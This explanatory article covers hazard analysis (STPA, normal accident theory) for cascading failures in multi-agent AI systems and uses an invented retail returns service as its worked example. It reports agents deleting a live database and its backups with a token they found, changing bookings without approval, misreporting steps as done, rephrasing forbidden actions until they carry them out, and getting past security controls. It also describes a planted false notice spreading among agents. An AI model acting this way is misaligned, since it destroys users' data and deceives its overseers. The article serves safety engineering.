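# Hazard analysis for cascading failures in AI agent deployments that span several services

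## What cascading failure and hazard analysis mean for AI agents

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm while its designers can still change it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls it "investigating an accident before it happens" in *An STPA Primer* (2013), a guide to the method she developed. Engineers have long used hazard analysis on aircraft and chemical plants, but its use on AI agents is newer. An agent is a language model that plans and acts in repeated steps, and companies have begun to connect agents to databases, booking systems, email and payments. One task may run through several of these systems, which makes cascading failures possible, where an error or delay in one system leads to a loss in another.

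### An invented returns service

In an invented example, a retailer runs its returns service with four agents. A coordinator agent reads each request and hands tasks to the other three: a refund agent that pays customers through a payment service, a stock agent that updates an inventory service, and a message agent that writes to customers through an email service. All four read and write a shared customer record. A human supervisor approves refunds above $200 and can pause the whole system. The service handles 4,000 requests a day with an average refund of $60, so the retailer would pay out about $240,000 a day if every request ended in a refund.

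Suppose a customer returns a $60 pair of shoes. The coordinator agent assigns the refund to the refund agent, which instructs the payment service to pay. The payment service pays, but its reply never arrives. After a wait, the refund agent marks the refund as failed in the customer record and sends the instruction again. The payment service treats this as a new instruction and pays another $60. This time the reply arrives, and the refund agent adds a line to the record showing that a $60 refund was paid.

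The record now shows one failed refund and one successful refund, but the customer has received $120. The message agent reads the record and emails the customer about a single $60 refund. The stock agent read the record between the two attempts, found a failed refund and left the shoes on hold, so the retailer cannot resell them. The coordinator agent finds a successful refund and closes the case. The supervisor sees none of this because neither payment comes near $200.

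One extra $60 payment is a small loss, but the retailer receives about 167 requests an hour if they arrive evenly around the clock. If the payment service kept paying for an hour while its replies failed to get through, the retailer would lose about $10,000 in second payments, even if the refund agent retried each request only once. Most of that money would go out in amounts too small to need approval.

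### Agents, services and hand-offs

An agent differs from an ordinary chatbot or script in that it runs in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a model that plans how to make progress, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back as input. Each such action is a tool call. For example, the refund agent outputs a request to pay $60 on a certain order, the software sends the request to the payment service, and any reply becomes part of what the model reads next.

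A service, such as the payment service here, is a separately run system that an agent acts on through an interface. The retailer chooses which instructions to send, but not how the payment company's software handles a repeated instruction.

A hand-off, in which one agent passes a task or result to another, can go wrong even when everything in it is true. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company chatbot that passes on a contractor's request for a flight to Sydney. The plain-text message is accurate but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

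Reid and colleagues use the term "cascading reliability failures" for cases in which one agent's erroneous output becomes another agent's accepted input. This definition doesn't cover the returns cascade, which begins with a missing reply rather than an agent's mistake. In a wider sense, a cascading failure is a chain in which an error or delay in one agent, service or person causes unsafe behaviour in others.

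There is little evidence about how often cascading failures happen in agent deployments, partly because few organisations have built anything like the invented returns service. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. Companies that did chain agents mostly used one-way hand-offs with the full context attached, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, nevertheless lists cascading failures across interconnected systems among the risks of giving agents tools and access. A company that waits for an accident record before analysing its deployment may have an accident of its own before there is a record to learn from.

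### Losses and hazards

Hazard analysis depends on distinguishing harm from danger, which everyday speech often confuses. A loss is an outcome that the people affected find unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook is the standard introduction to Leveson's method, count death, injury, leaked information, a failed mission and a damaged reputation as losses. Money that the retailer pays twice and cannot recover is also a loss.

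A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power plant to explain the difference between a hazard and a loss. Engineers can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, but they cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the distance to the nearest town. The release is the hazard, and whether people die from it depends on the wind and the distance to the town. In the returns service, "the retailer has paid out more on a return than it owes" is a hazard. An honest customer might send the extra $60 back, leaving no lasting loss, but the designers cannot count on that.

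The missing reply is one possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard or a loss in itself. An analyst who starts from "lost reply" will look for lost replies, and may never notice that the coordinator agent could hand over the same return twice, which would put the same $120 in the customer's account even if every reply arrived.

### Broken parts and inadequate control

Most older methods of hazard analysis treat an accident as a chain of failures. In Leveson and Thomas's example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. An engineer can prevent the accident by breaking any link in the chain, for example with corrosion-resistant metal, thicker walls or barriers. *An STPA Primer* traces this model from Heinrich's row of dominoes in the 1930s to Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of 1990, in which an accident happens when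 the holes in successive defences line up. Fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures behind it, are based on the same idea.

Some accidents happen even though no component fails. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, describes one at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. One day a signal reported low oil in a gearbox, so the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just been added and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere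 through the relief valve. Every component, including the software, did what its specification required, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow had already named such events "system accidents".

A less harmful case in Leveson and Thomas more closely resembles the situation of an agent that calls outside services, because it involves two businesses that had not planned for each other. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could drag the cars off.

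An analyst can describe the returns cascade either way. As a chain of events, it runs from a lost reply to a retry, a double payment and a misleading record, which suggests improving the connection. But the same double payment occurs if the reply arrives one second after the refund agent stops waiting, and in that case nothing has broken. The payment service carries out two valid instructions, the refund agent retries a refund that appears to have failed, and the message agent reports what the record shows. The service lacks both a way for the refund agent to check whether the money has gone out and a rule against paying twice, and even a perfect network connection would provide neither.

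The contrast is easy to overstate. Parts do break, and Leveson and Thomas treat the chain of failures as a special case within their own model, which they present as an extension of it. A determined defender of the older picture could also call the retry a "failure" of the refund agent. The label explains very little, though. Leveson's 2004 paper complains of fault trees with a box that reads "Software Fails", which leaves out what the software did and why that was dangerous. (The same paper files "cascading failures" under accidents from broken parts, a narrower use of the phrase than the one adopted above.)

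*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to AI. Safety engineers accept that people will err, and they design procedures and equipment to contain the errors. The paper proposes the same for agents, with attention to the surrounding system and its interfaces as well as to the model's training. It is a short position paper without experiments, but one weakness it lists, that agents can misreport their own actions, bears directly on the returns service. In the paper's example, an agent completes only the first and last steps of a five-step task but reports all five as done. The retailer's shared customer record consists largely of agents' reports of their own actions, so it is weak evidence of what the services did.

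### STAMP and the four steps of STPA

Leveson built the idea of inadequate control into an accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she set out in the 2004 paper and developed in *Engineering a Safer World*. In STAMP, safety depends on controllers enforcing safety constraints, which are the conditions a system must meet to prevent hazards. A controller is any person, program or agent that issues commands, called control actions, to change the state of something else. It receives feedback about that state and keeps a process model, which is its current representation of the thing it controls. Many accidents begin when the process model stops matching the real state, as when the refund agent's process model lists the customer as unpaid after the customer has received the money. Leveson's latest statement of the theory, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*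 (2026), defines risk by the ability of the controls to enforce the constraints, instead of the usual product of failure probability and severity. This definition suits agents because a retailer would have no trustworthy failure rates for them.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the procedure built on STAMP, a theory of causes. Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps.

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The people with a stake in the system agree on the losses they want to prevent, and the analysts work out which hazards could lead there. They then turn each hazard around to get a safety constraint. "The retailer has paid out more on a return than it owes" becomes "the retailer must not pay out more on a return than it owes".

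2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The supervisor would stand at the top of the retailer's diagram and the outside services at the bottom. An arrow means only that a command or report can travel that way, with no promise that it will arrive or that anything will obey it. Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs to choose a safe command.

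3. List the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analysts ask when it would create a hazard to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The answer always includes a context. Issuing refunds is the refund agent's job, and issuing one after the customer has already received the money is unsafe.

4. Write the loss scenarios, which explain how these things could come about. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command. Others explain how a correct command could go astray on its way or have the wrong effect. The missing reply enters the analysis only here. Leveson and Thomas warn of a common flaw in which a controller assumes, without feedback, that its earlier command worked. The refund agent makes the opposite assumption on equally little evidence.

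According to Leveson, engineers use STPA widely in aviation, defence and the car industry. Security agencies have started to recommend similar methods to users of AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use system-theoretic approaches to analyse security. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the document in May as joint guidance from agencies in five countries.

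### Finding a cascade on paper

The retailer might have found the double refund on paper before launch, because the analysis needs very little to begin. Leveson and Thomas say that an analyst can start with one controller, one control action and one controlled process, long before anyone has written code. An analyst can use a diagram to ask what the refund agent does if no reply comes, without understanding how a language model works inside. The example is invented and proves nothing by itself, since its author knew the answer before drawing the system.

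The method is also harder to apply to agents than to a brake controller. Bellay and colleagues point out that small changes in a model's input can produce large changes in its behavior, and that an agent may reject a forbidden action, rephrase it several times and eventually carry it out. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. If the gym's interface openly offered a command to remove people from waiting lists, an analyst should have included it in the control structure and asked in the third step when it was unsafe. But the diagram would have omitted this action if the assistant used a loophole that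 the designers had never noticed.

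## Judging how tightly coupled a deployment is

Hazard analysis takes skilled people's time, so a company that runs many agents cannot study all of them in the same depth. It can decide where to start by asking how quickly a mistake would turn into a loss, and whether anyone could step in first. Charles Perrow, who coined the term "system accidents", made this question half of a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), published five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

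### Perrow's argument

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article that restates the theory, Perrow starts from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all fail. Engineers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms, which deal with most failures one at a time.

The second premise concerns interactive complexity, the degree to which a system's parts can interact in ways that designers and operators do not expect. In a complex system, two or more small failures occasionally combine unexpectedly, get past the safeguards, and confuse the operators, who often have only indirect signs of what is happening.

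The third premise is tight coupling, in which parts affect each other quickly and with little slack. Operators need time to understand a strange failure, and in a tightly coupled system it spreads before they do. Perrow concludes that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that more care would not have prevented. He calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the system's structure, even if it is very rare.

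Three Mile Island was Perrow's model case. Four things failed there, three of which had failed before and one of which was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but the combination produced correct yet misleading readings. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made the situation worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow credits the insight that saved the rest to someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

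Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers understand a failure even when they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can replace an absent teacher or retract a mistaken decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

The hypothetical returns service is complex in Perrow's sense mainly because all four agents rely on the shared customer record, which shows only indirectly what the payment service has done. The returns service's coupling is harder to judge.

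### Five questions about coupling

Perrow's article describes a tightly coupled system as one where processing cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and staff and supplies have little slack. Any buffers or substitutes were deliberately designed in, whereas loosely coupled systems often have some by luck. The table turns these traits into questions about an agent deployment and adds reversibility, which is not on Perrow's list, although his university example relies on it.

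| Property | Question | Invented returns service |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | How soon does a command take effect, and what would a longer wait cost? | Money leaves within seconds. A wait of a few hours would cost customers little. |
| Order of steps | Could the steps run in another order, or pause halfway? | Yes, but the message and stock agents act on the record without waiting for proof of payment. |
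| Spare capacity | Who has time to deal with a sudden rise in problems? | One supervisor. At two minutes each, an hour's requests would take about five and a half hours to check. |
| Substitutes | If an agent or service stops or gives wrong answers, what else could do its job? | Staff could pay urgent refunds by hand. Nothing replaces the customer record. |
| Reversibility | Can the company undo the action, and at what cost? | It can release a stock hold at any time. It can recover a payment only if the customer cooperates, and it cannot recall an email. |

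The service is tightly coupled as built because it has no step at which a refund waits. The retailer could add one, since a refund can be put on hold, unlike a nuclear reaction, which operators cannot pause while they investigate an odd reading.

An accident in April 2026 shows the difference between a planned buffer and a lucky one. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) describes how Jer Crane, a developer building a small software company called PocketOS, gave a coding agent a routine task in a test environment. After running into a credential mismatch, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. According to MPT Solutions' *The AI Didn't Delete Your Database. Your Missing Agent Pipeline Did*, a single command destroyed both because the hosting company, Railway, stored the backups in the same volume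 as the database. PocketOS recovered its data only because Railway happened to have earlier snapshots. An analyst would have learned more by asking whether one command could reach both the data and the backups than by asking whether backups existed.

### From power plants to AI

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) applied Perrow's theory to AI long before companies gave agents access to live databases. Maas argued that AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions because they are opaque and many act too fast for a human supervisor to halt an error in time. Safety features can themselves cause accidents, Maas added, because every monitor or automatic fail-safe is one more part that can fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly. The refund agent's retry is a safeguard of this kind. It is meant to ensure that customers get their money when an instruction is lost, but it causes the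 second payment.

Maas made an exception for AI systems whose output passes through a slow human organisation. A court that receives a computer's assessment of a defendant still takes time to act on it, which gives someone a chance to spot an error. A company that replaces a clerk with an agent may remove such a delay without realising it was a safeguard. In the returns service, the exception covers only refunds above $200, which wait for the supervisor.

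In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged AI to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected this to change. The PocketOS agent did its damage without a second model, because it had access to a token and a live service. Bianchi and colleagues proposed a confirmation screen that requires a person to approve an operation before it goes ahead. This loosens the coupling only if the person reads the screen. Maas had already warned that operators who trust an automated system may approve its incorrect requests out of habit.

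Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned the theory into a scoring sheet. In their account, whether people step in soon enough depends on four things:

- the delay between the AI's output and its effect
- how well operators can observe the system
- how much attention they pay to it
- whether they can correct a problem once they find it

The returns service would do badly on the first two, because the delay is a matter of seconds and the supervisor relies on the agents' own reports. It would do well on the fourth, because the supervisor can pause everything. But a pause does not bring back money already gone, so the table lists reversibility separately. Williams and Yampolskiy also rate the risk of a system accident by combining coupling with complexity. A system that is only tightly coupled or only complex rates as medium, and one that is both gets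 the highest rating, "catastrophic".

Agents that run a company's computer systems could make a failure harder to understand while it is happening. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, wants agents to respond first when software breaks and to page a human only when they meet something they cannot solve. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases, but worries about agents trying to repair a fault that is beyond them and making it worse. People would join late and have to separate the original fault from the effects of the failed repairs, perhaps while the agents were still attempting more.

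The two disagree about whether an agent will recognise when it needs help. Hochstein is making a forecast, and he describes no incident that followed this course. As evidence that agents behave in ways people would not expect, he cites the 2026 security breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave*, offers some further support from a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which found that automated systems can interfere with the flight crew's work. Something had already gone wrong in all eighteen, so the finding is little evidence of how often automation interferes.

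### Objections to the theory

Critics doubt that anyone can use Perrow's theory to identify dangerous systems in advance. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that it applies to a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are too ill-defined to determine which ones. He also finds it of little use for policy. In a later paper on the state of the field, *Issues in safety science*, he concludes that the theory fails to explain any real accident.

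Perrow concedes part of this. He accepts that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all four. He considers ordinary component failures far more common than system accidents. He also changed his mind somewhat after the Y2K date change. Many people had feared that date errors would set off failures across connected computers, but although there were many failures, they stayed isolated. Perrow credited much of this to repairs made in advance, but he also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

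Definitions of tight coupling do vary. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls a process tightly coupled if it must finish within a certain period once it has begun. Williams and Yampolskiy define tight coupling by the number and strength of connections. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are so close and similar that bad behaviour spreads quickly among them. The returns service is loosely coupled by AHRQ's definition, since refunds can wait, but tightly coupled by Williams and Yampolskiy's.

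Numerical scores for coupling can still be arbitrary. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that grades finer than loose, medium and tight are likely to be arbitrary, yet they score coupling from 1 to 5. They also estimate the worst damage from a robot vacuum cleaner at a few hundred dollars, but acknowledge in a footnote that a similar robot has since become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

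Perrow's best reply is a study in which Wolf and Berniker measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants. By his account, their results support the theory. The study covers only one industry, though, and measures that work for chemical plants may not work for agents. The five questions can help a retailer find weak points, but the answers do not give the probability of an accident.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling increase risk, but deny that they make accidents inevitable. They argue that Perrow reaches that conclusion because he considers only redundancy as a way to make a system safer. Redundancy does add complexity, and it can itself cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature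 broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or decouple its parts. They don't need to foresee every cause of an accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship. In their view, designers choose tight coupling because it makes a system faster or more capable.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Perrow's article also recommends decoupling. It describes how air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. But Perrow is more doubtful that anyone will pay for decoupling. He notes that Canadian reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. The retailer's choice is easier because delaying a refund by an hour or two costs it almost nothing. A firm whose trading agents make money by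 being fast would find Perrow's doubts harder to dismiss.

### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, which seems to contradict Perrow. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the power grid to find out how. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises the habits they found. These organisations study near misses and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They seek several interpretations of any event, keep a small group of people fully aware of current operations, practise dealing with surprises, and let anyone halt the work.

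Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot reach this standard. His example is face recognition by the South Wales police, who caught 234 wanted people at 15 public events but also had 2,451 false alarms. He can imagine a police force checking every alarm at a public event, but an officer with a body camera who is facing an armed suspect could not do so.

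Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations in these studies were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The good safety record of these organisations therefore supports Perrow. Dulac and colleagues also quote La Porte and Paula Consolini's remark that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which few companies could say of their AI agents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) points out that mature industries built up their safety norms over decades, often after accidents, while AI developers are working theirs out as they deploy.

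One carrier practice does suit agents, which is letting anyone stop an operation. Perrow thought that tight coupling calls for central control, because only the top of an organisation can see the whole system, while complexity calls for local control, because only people near a fault can understand it. He saw no clear way to have both. On a carrier even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but Dulac and colleagues note that this authority doesn't extend to ordering a landing to go ahead. A retailer could likewise let any of its agents stop refunds but let only the supervisor restart them.

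Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories by considering time. An inevitable accident hardly matters in practice if it is likely to happen long after the system is retired. How soon it is likely to happen depends partly on how many tasks the system handles. If an unlucky combination of events affects one return in a million, a clerk who handles 20 returns a day would encounter it about once in 137 years. The invented returns service, which handles 4,000 a day, would encounter it about once in 250 days.

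### A time budget for refunds

There is no agreed measure of coupling as a whole, but a company can measure the part that concerns time. A time budget compares how long people need to stop a fault with how long they have before it does harm.

Suppose that replies from the payment service start to go missing, as in the first example, and the refund agent begins to pay customers twice. Someone notices after 30 minutes. The supervisor takes 20 minutes to decide on a pause, and the pause takes 10 minutes to come into force. The number of duplicate refunds that leave in the meantime is:

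duplicates = requests per hour × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop − hold)

Times are in hours, and a negative result counts as zero. The hold is the time between the agent's refund instruction and the money leaving. There is currently no hold and the response takes one hour, so all the duplicate refunds from that hour, about 167, go out and cost about $10,000.

If every refund instruction, including a retry, waits for 90 minutes, the pause takes effect 30 minutes before the first duplicate would go out, and the retailer loses nothing. With a 45-minute hold, the pause would come 15 minutes too late, and about 42 duplicates would go out, at a cost of $2,500.

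The hold helps only if someone can see the duplicates while they are held. If the retailer finds them by checking what has left its bank account, the 30 minutes start when the hold ends, and 167 duplicates still go out. The pause must also cancel any instructions already being held.

Thirty minutes is optimistic for this service, because the supervisor sees only refunds above $200. If the first warning came from a bank statement 24 hours after the fault began, the response would take 24.5 hours and the loss would reach about $245,000, of which a 90-minute hold would save only $15,000. People can be slow to notice a fault even when they are working directly with an agent. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using a coding agent to update a website and thought everything was normal. By the time he realised otherwise,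 the agent had begun to destroy the live site, including a database with years of course data.

The calculation overstates the loss by treating every request as a refund and every reply as lost. It could also understate the loss, because it assumes that requests arrive evenly and that the agent retries only once. At three times the usual rate, perhaps after a holiday, the same hour would cost $30,000, and repeated retries would add to that.

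The 20-minute estimate for a decision may be the least reliable, because it assumes that the supervisor understands what is going wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island were still misreading their plant after two hours. If Hochstein is right about failed repairs, agents that try to fix a fault themselves would lengthen this part of the response. The retailer can at least test its estimates before launch by planting a duplicate refund in a trial run and timing how long the staff take to find and stop it.

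An analyst can make the same comparison for each action an agent can take to decide how much analysis it needs. Putting stock on hold is easy to undo, so a short review is enough. Refunds without a hold need a full analysis before launch, because the money leaves before anyone can react and may not come back. Emails to customers also need a full analysis if a wrong message could do serious harm, because they can't be recalled. If refunds are held for 90 minutes, the analysis can focus on whether staff would notice the duplicates and whether the pause would work. A retailer might reasonably accept the risk of losing $10,000, but not rely on an untested detection time when it could lose $245,000.

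A time budget works only for a failure that someone has already thought of. The calculation above, for example, began with the known chain behind the double refund. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions, which the five questions do not provide.

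## Mapping how one error spreads across agents and services

Analysts can start by looking for six routes an error can take through any system that joins agents to services: a wrong output that another agent accepts as fact, a loosely worded hand-off, a stale or corrupted record, retries that overload a service, a flaw in a model that several agents share, and a task that stops halfway and cannot be reversed. These routes often combine. In the invented returns service, the double refund required both a retry and a misleading record.

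### Wrong outputs that other agents accept

When an agent writes something false, the next agent receives it as plain text, with nothing to show whether it is a checked fact or a guess. That agent builds on the claim and repeats it. An agent further along then finds the claim in two places and has more reason to trust it, although both come from the same mistake.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how widely one claim spreads among agents. They built a team of three or four agents, with roles such as engineer and reviewer, in each of six frameworks (software packages for connecting agents). They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's standing instructions, then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding those that rejected it. In five frameworks every agent eventually adopted the notice, and in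 the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. Giving one agent the job of reviewer did not reliably stop the spread.

How far the notice spread depended heavily on where it started. Two of the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, have a central agent that directs the others. A notice planted with the central agent reached the whole team, but when it started with a worker, the rate was only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The retailer's coordinator is also a central agent, but the retailer couldn't count on the same protection from errors that start elsewhere, because its other agents can reach one another through the shared customer record.

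These results are for errors in an agent's own instructions, which carry more authority than a remark from another agent. When Xie and colleagues put an undisguised false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the final product in almost no runs in most settings. The worst setting was a team working on maths problems, where it got through in 46.7% of runs. Deliberately disguised claims reached the final product much more often.

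Xie and colleagues also model the spread in the way epidemiologists model an infection. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts a claim after reading a message from an agent that already holds it, and let δ be the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. An agent escapes only if every message it reads fails to convince it, so its chance of adopting the claim in one round is:

chance of adoption = 1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)(1 − βs₃)…

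Here s₁ is the chance that the first agent it reads from already holds the claim, s₂ is the chance for the second, and so on. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if β × ρ > δ. The spectral radius of the network, ρ, measures how strongly messages can circulate. It is 4 for a team of five agents that all read each other, and 0 for a chain where messages only move forward, because no message returns to an earlier agent.

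To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave teams of five agents a random codeword and tracked its spread over five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. The table shows their estimates alongside ρ for each layout.

| Layout | β | δ | ρ | β × ρ | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent with four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
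| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The rule works for the first two layouts and fails for the chain. It predicts no growth there, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents, because a claim can spread without circulating if each agent passes it on. Xie and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. The codeword had no meaning, so β in this experiment measures how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they treat a claim as true.

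*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case of the same one-way movement. Agents worked in sequence to produce a forecast, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

Many teams of agents make errors and still reach the right answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, collected 3,211 debates in which a team of agents discussed a question over several rounds and answered it wrongly. In 94.9% of them, the team failed to recover from or correct an error, but this is true almost by definition of a debate that ends in a wrong answer. Their comparison with 500 successful debates is better evidence, because the model that labelled the errors was not given the outcome of each debate. It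 found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successes and failures, but a persistent wrong framing appeared in 8% of successes and 60% of failures.

On two sets of questions, Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, whereas increasing a team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. They used open-weight models, some of them small, and none of the debates involved moving money. Still, the result suggests that the retailer would gain more from checking refunds against the payment service's records than from asking a fifth agent to review them.

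### Loosely worded hand-offs

A hand-off can cause a loss even if no agent says anything false. In the invented returns service, a customer buys two pairs of $60 shoes in one order and sends back one. The coordinator agent tells the refund agent to refund the shoes on that order. The refund agent finds two pairs and pays $120, which is below the supervisor's $200 limit. The message agent confirms the amount, and the stock agent waits for a second pair that the customer has kept.

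*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists misinterpretation and lost information among the ways communication between agents fails. This earlier framework, from the team behind *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, also describes a "deficient theory of mind", in which an agent works from wrong assumptions about what another agent knows. The coordinator agent's message fits that description, because it is clear only to a reader who knows which pair came back.

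*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents the largest public catalogue of failures in teams of agents. Cemri and colleagues closely analysed 150 traces, which are complete records of an agent team's work on a task. From these they derived MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the result. The full dataset, *MAD*, holds 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, eight benchmarks and five language models.

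A language model labelled the traces in the full set, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that language models acting as judges can disagree about why a run failed, even when given the same material and definitions. MAST is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a source of failure rates for a new deployment. Its traces also come from benchmark tasks, where failures are wrong answers or broken programs rather than, for example, payments that someone has to recover.

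*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to newer models. Proceeding despite an ambiguity was fairly rare, with a prevalence of 6.8%. Incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones much more clearly. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of that gap is inevitable, because a check that catches the error often turns a failure into a success. Still, the gap suggests that the retailer should look beyond the wording of its hand-offs. The instruction about the shoes costs money only because no one compares the $120 refund with the single pair in the returned parcel.

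### Stale and corrupted records

The information an agent reads in a record can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. In the double refund, the shoes stayed on hold because nothing prompted the stock agent to reread the customer record after the refund agent updated it. A check helps only if the facts don't change before the agent acts, and slow agents leave more time for them to change.

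A corrupted record can do damage for longer. If the refund agent enters a $60 refund under the wrong customer, the coordinator agent may refuse to pay when that customer returns a pair of shoes a month later, because the record already shows a refund. By then the refund agent has long since finished its task, and an engineer who tests the coordinator will find no fault because it is working correctly.

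Xie and colleagues tried to measure how errors build up in shared work. The team had accumulated an average of 1.0 round of contaminated material when they intervened at the second step, and 3.9 rounds when they intervened at the sixth. They conclude that late corrections have to overcome a longer history of error. This is plausible, but their figures measure only the amount of contaminated material, not how often a correction succeeded.

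### Retries and overload

The 2025 framework by Reid and colleagues focuses on interactions between agents, so its six failure modes do not include retries. Retrying makes sense when a fault is brief, and a single retry adds little work. Retries become a problem when several layers of a system each retry without accounting for the others.

Suppose the coordinator agent hands over an unfinished refund up to three times. Each time, the refund agent issues the payment instruction up to three times, and the software beneath it sends each instruction up to three times. The payment service could then receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls for one return, even though each layer's designer may have thought three attempts a cautious limit. In general, if each of L layers makes up to a attempts, the last service can receive up to a^L calls, so a fourth layer would raise the maximum to 81. The maximum occurs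 only when every attempt appears to fail, as happens when a service stops replying.

If the payment service paid on every call but its replies were lost, one $60 return could cost the retailer $1,620, and each payment would be too small to need the supervisor's approval. In an hour with about 167 returns, the service could make 4,500 payments totaling $270,000, of which the retailer owed $10,000.

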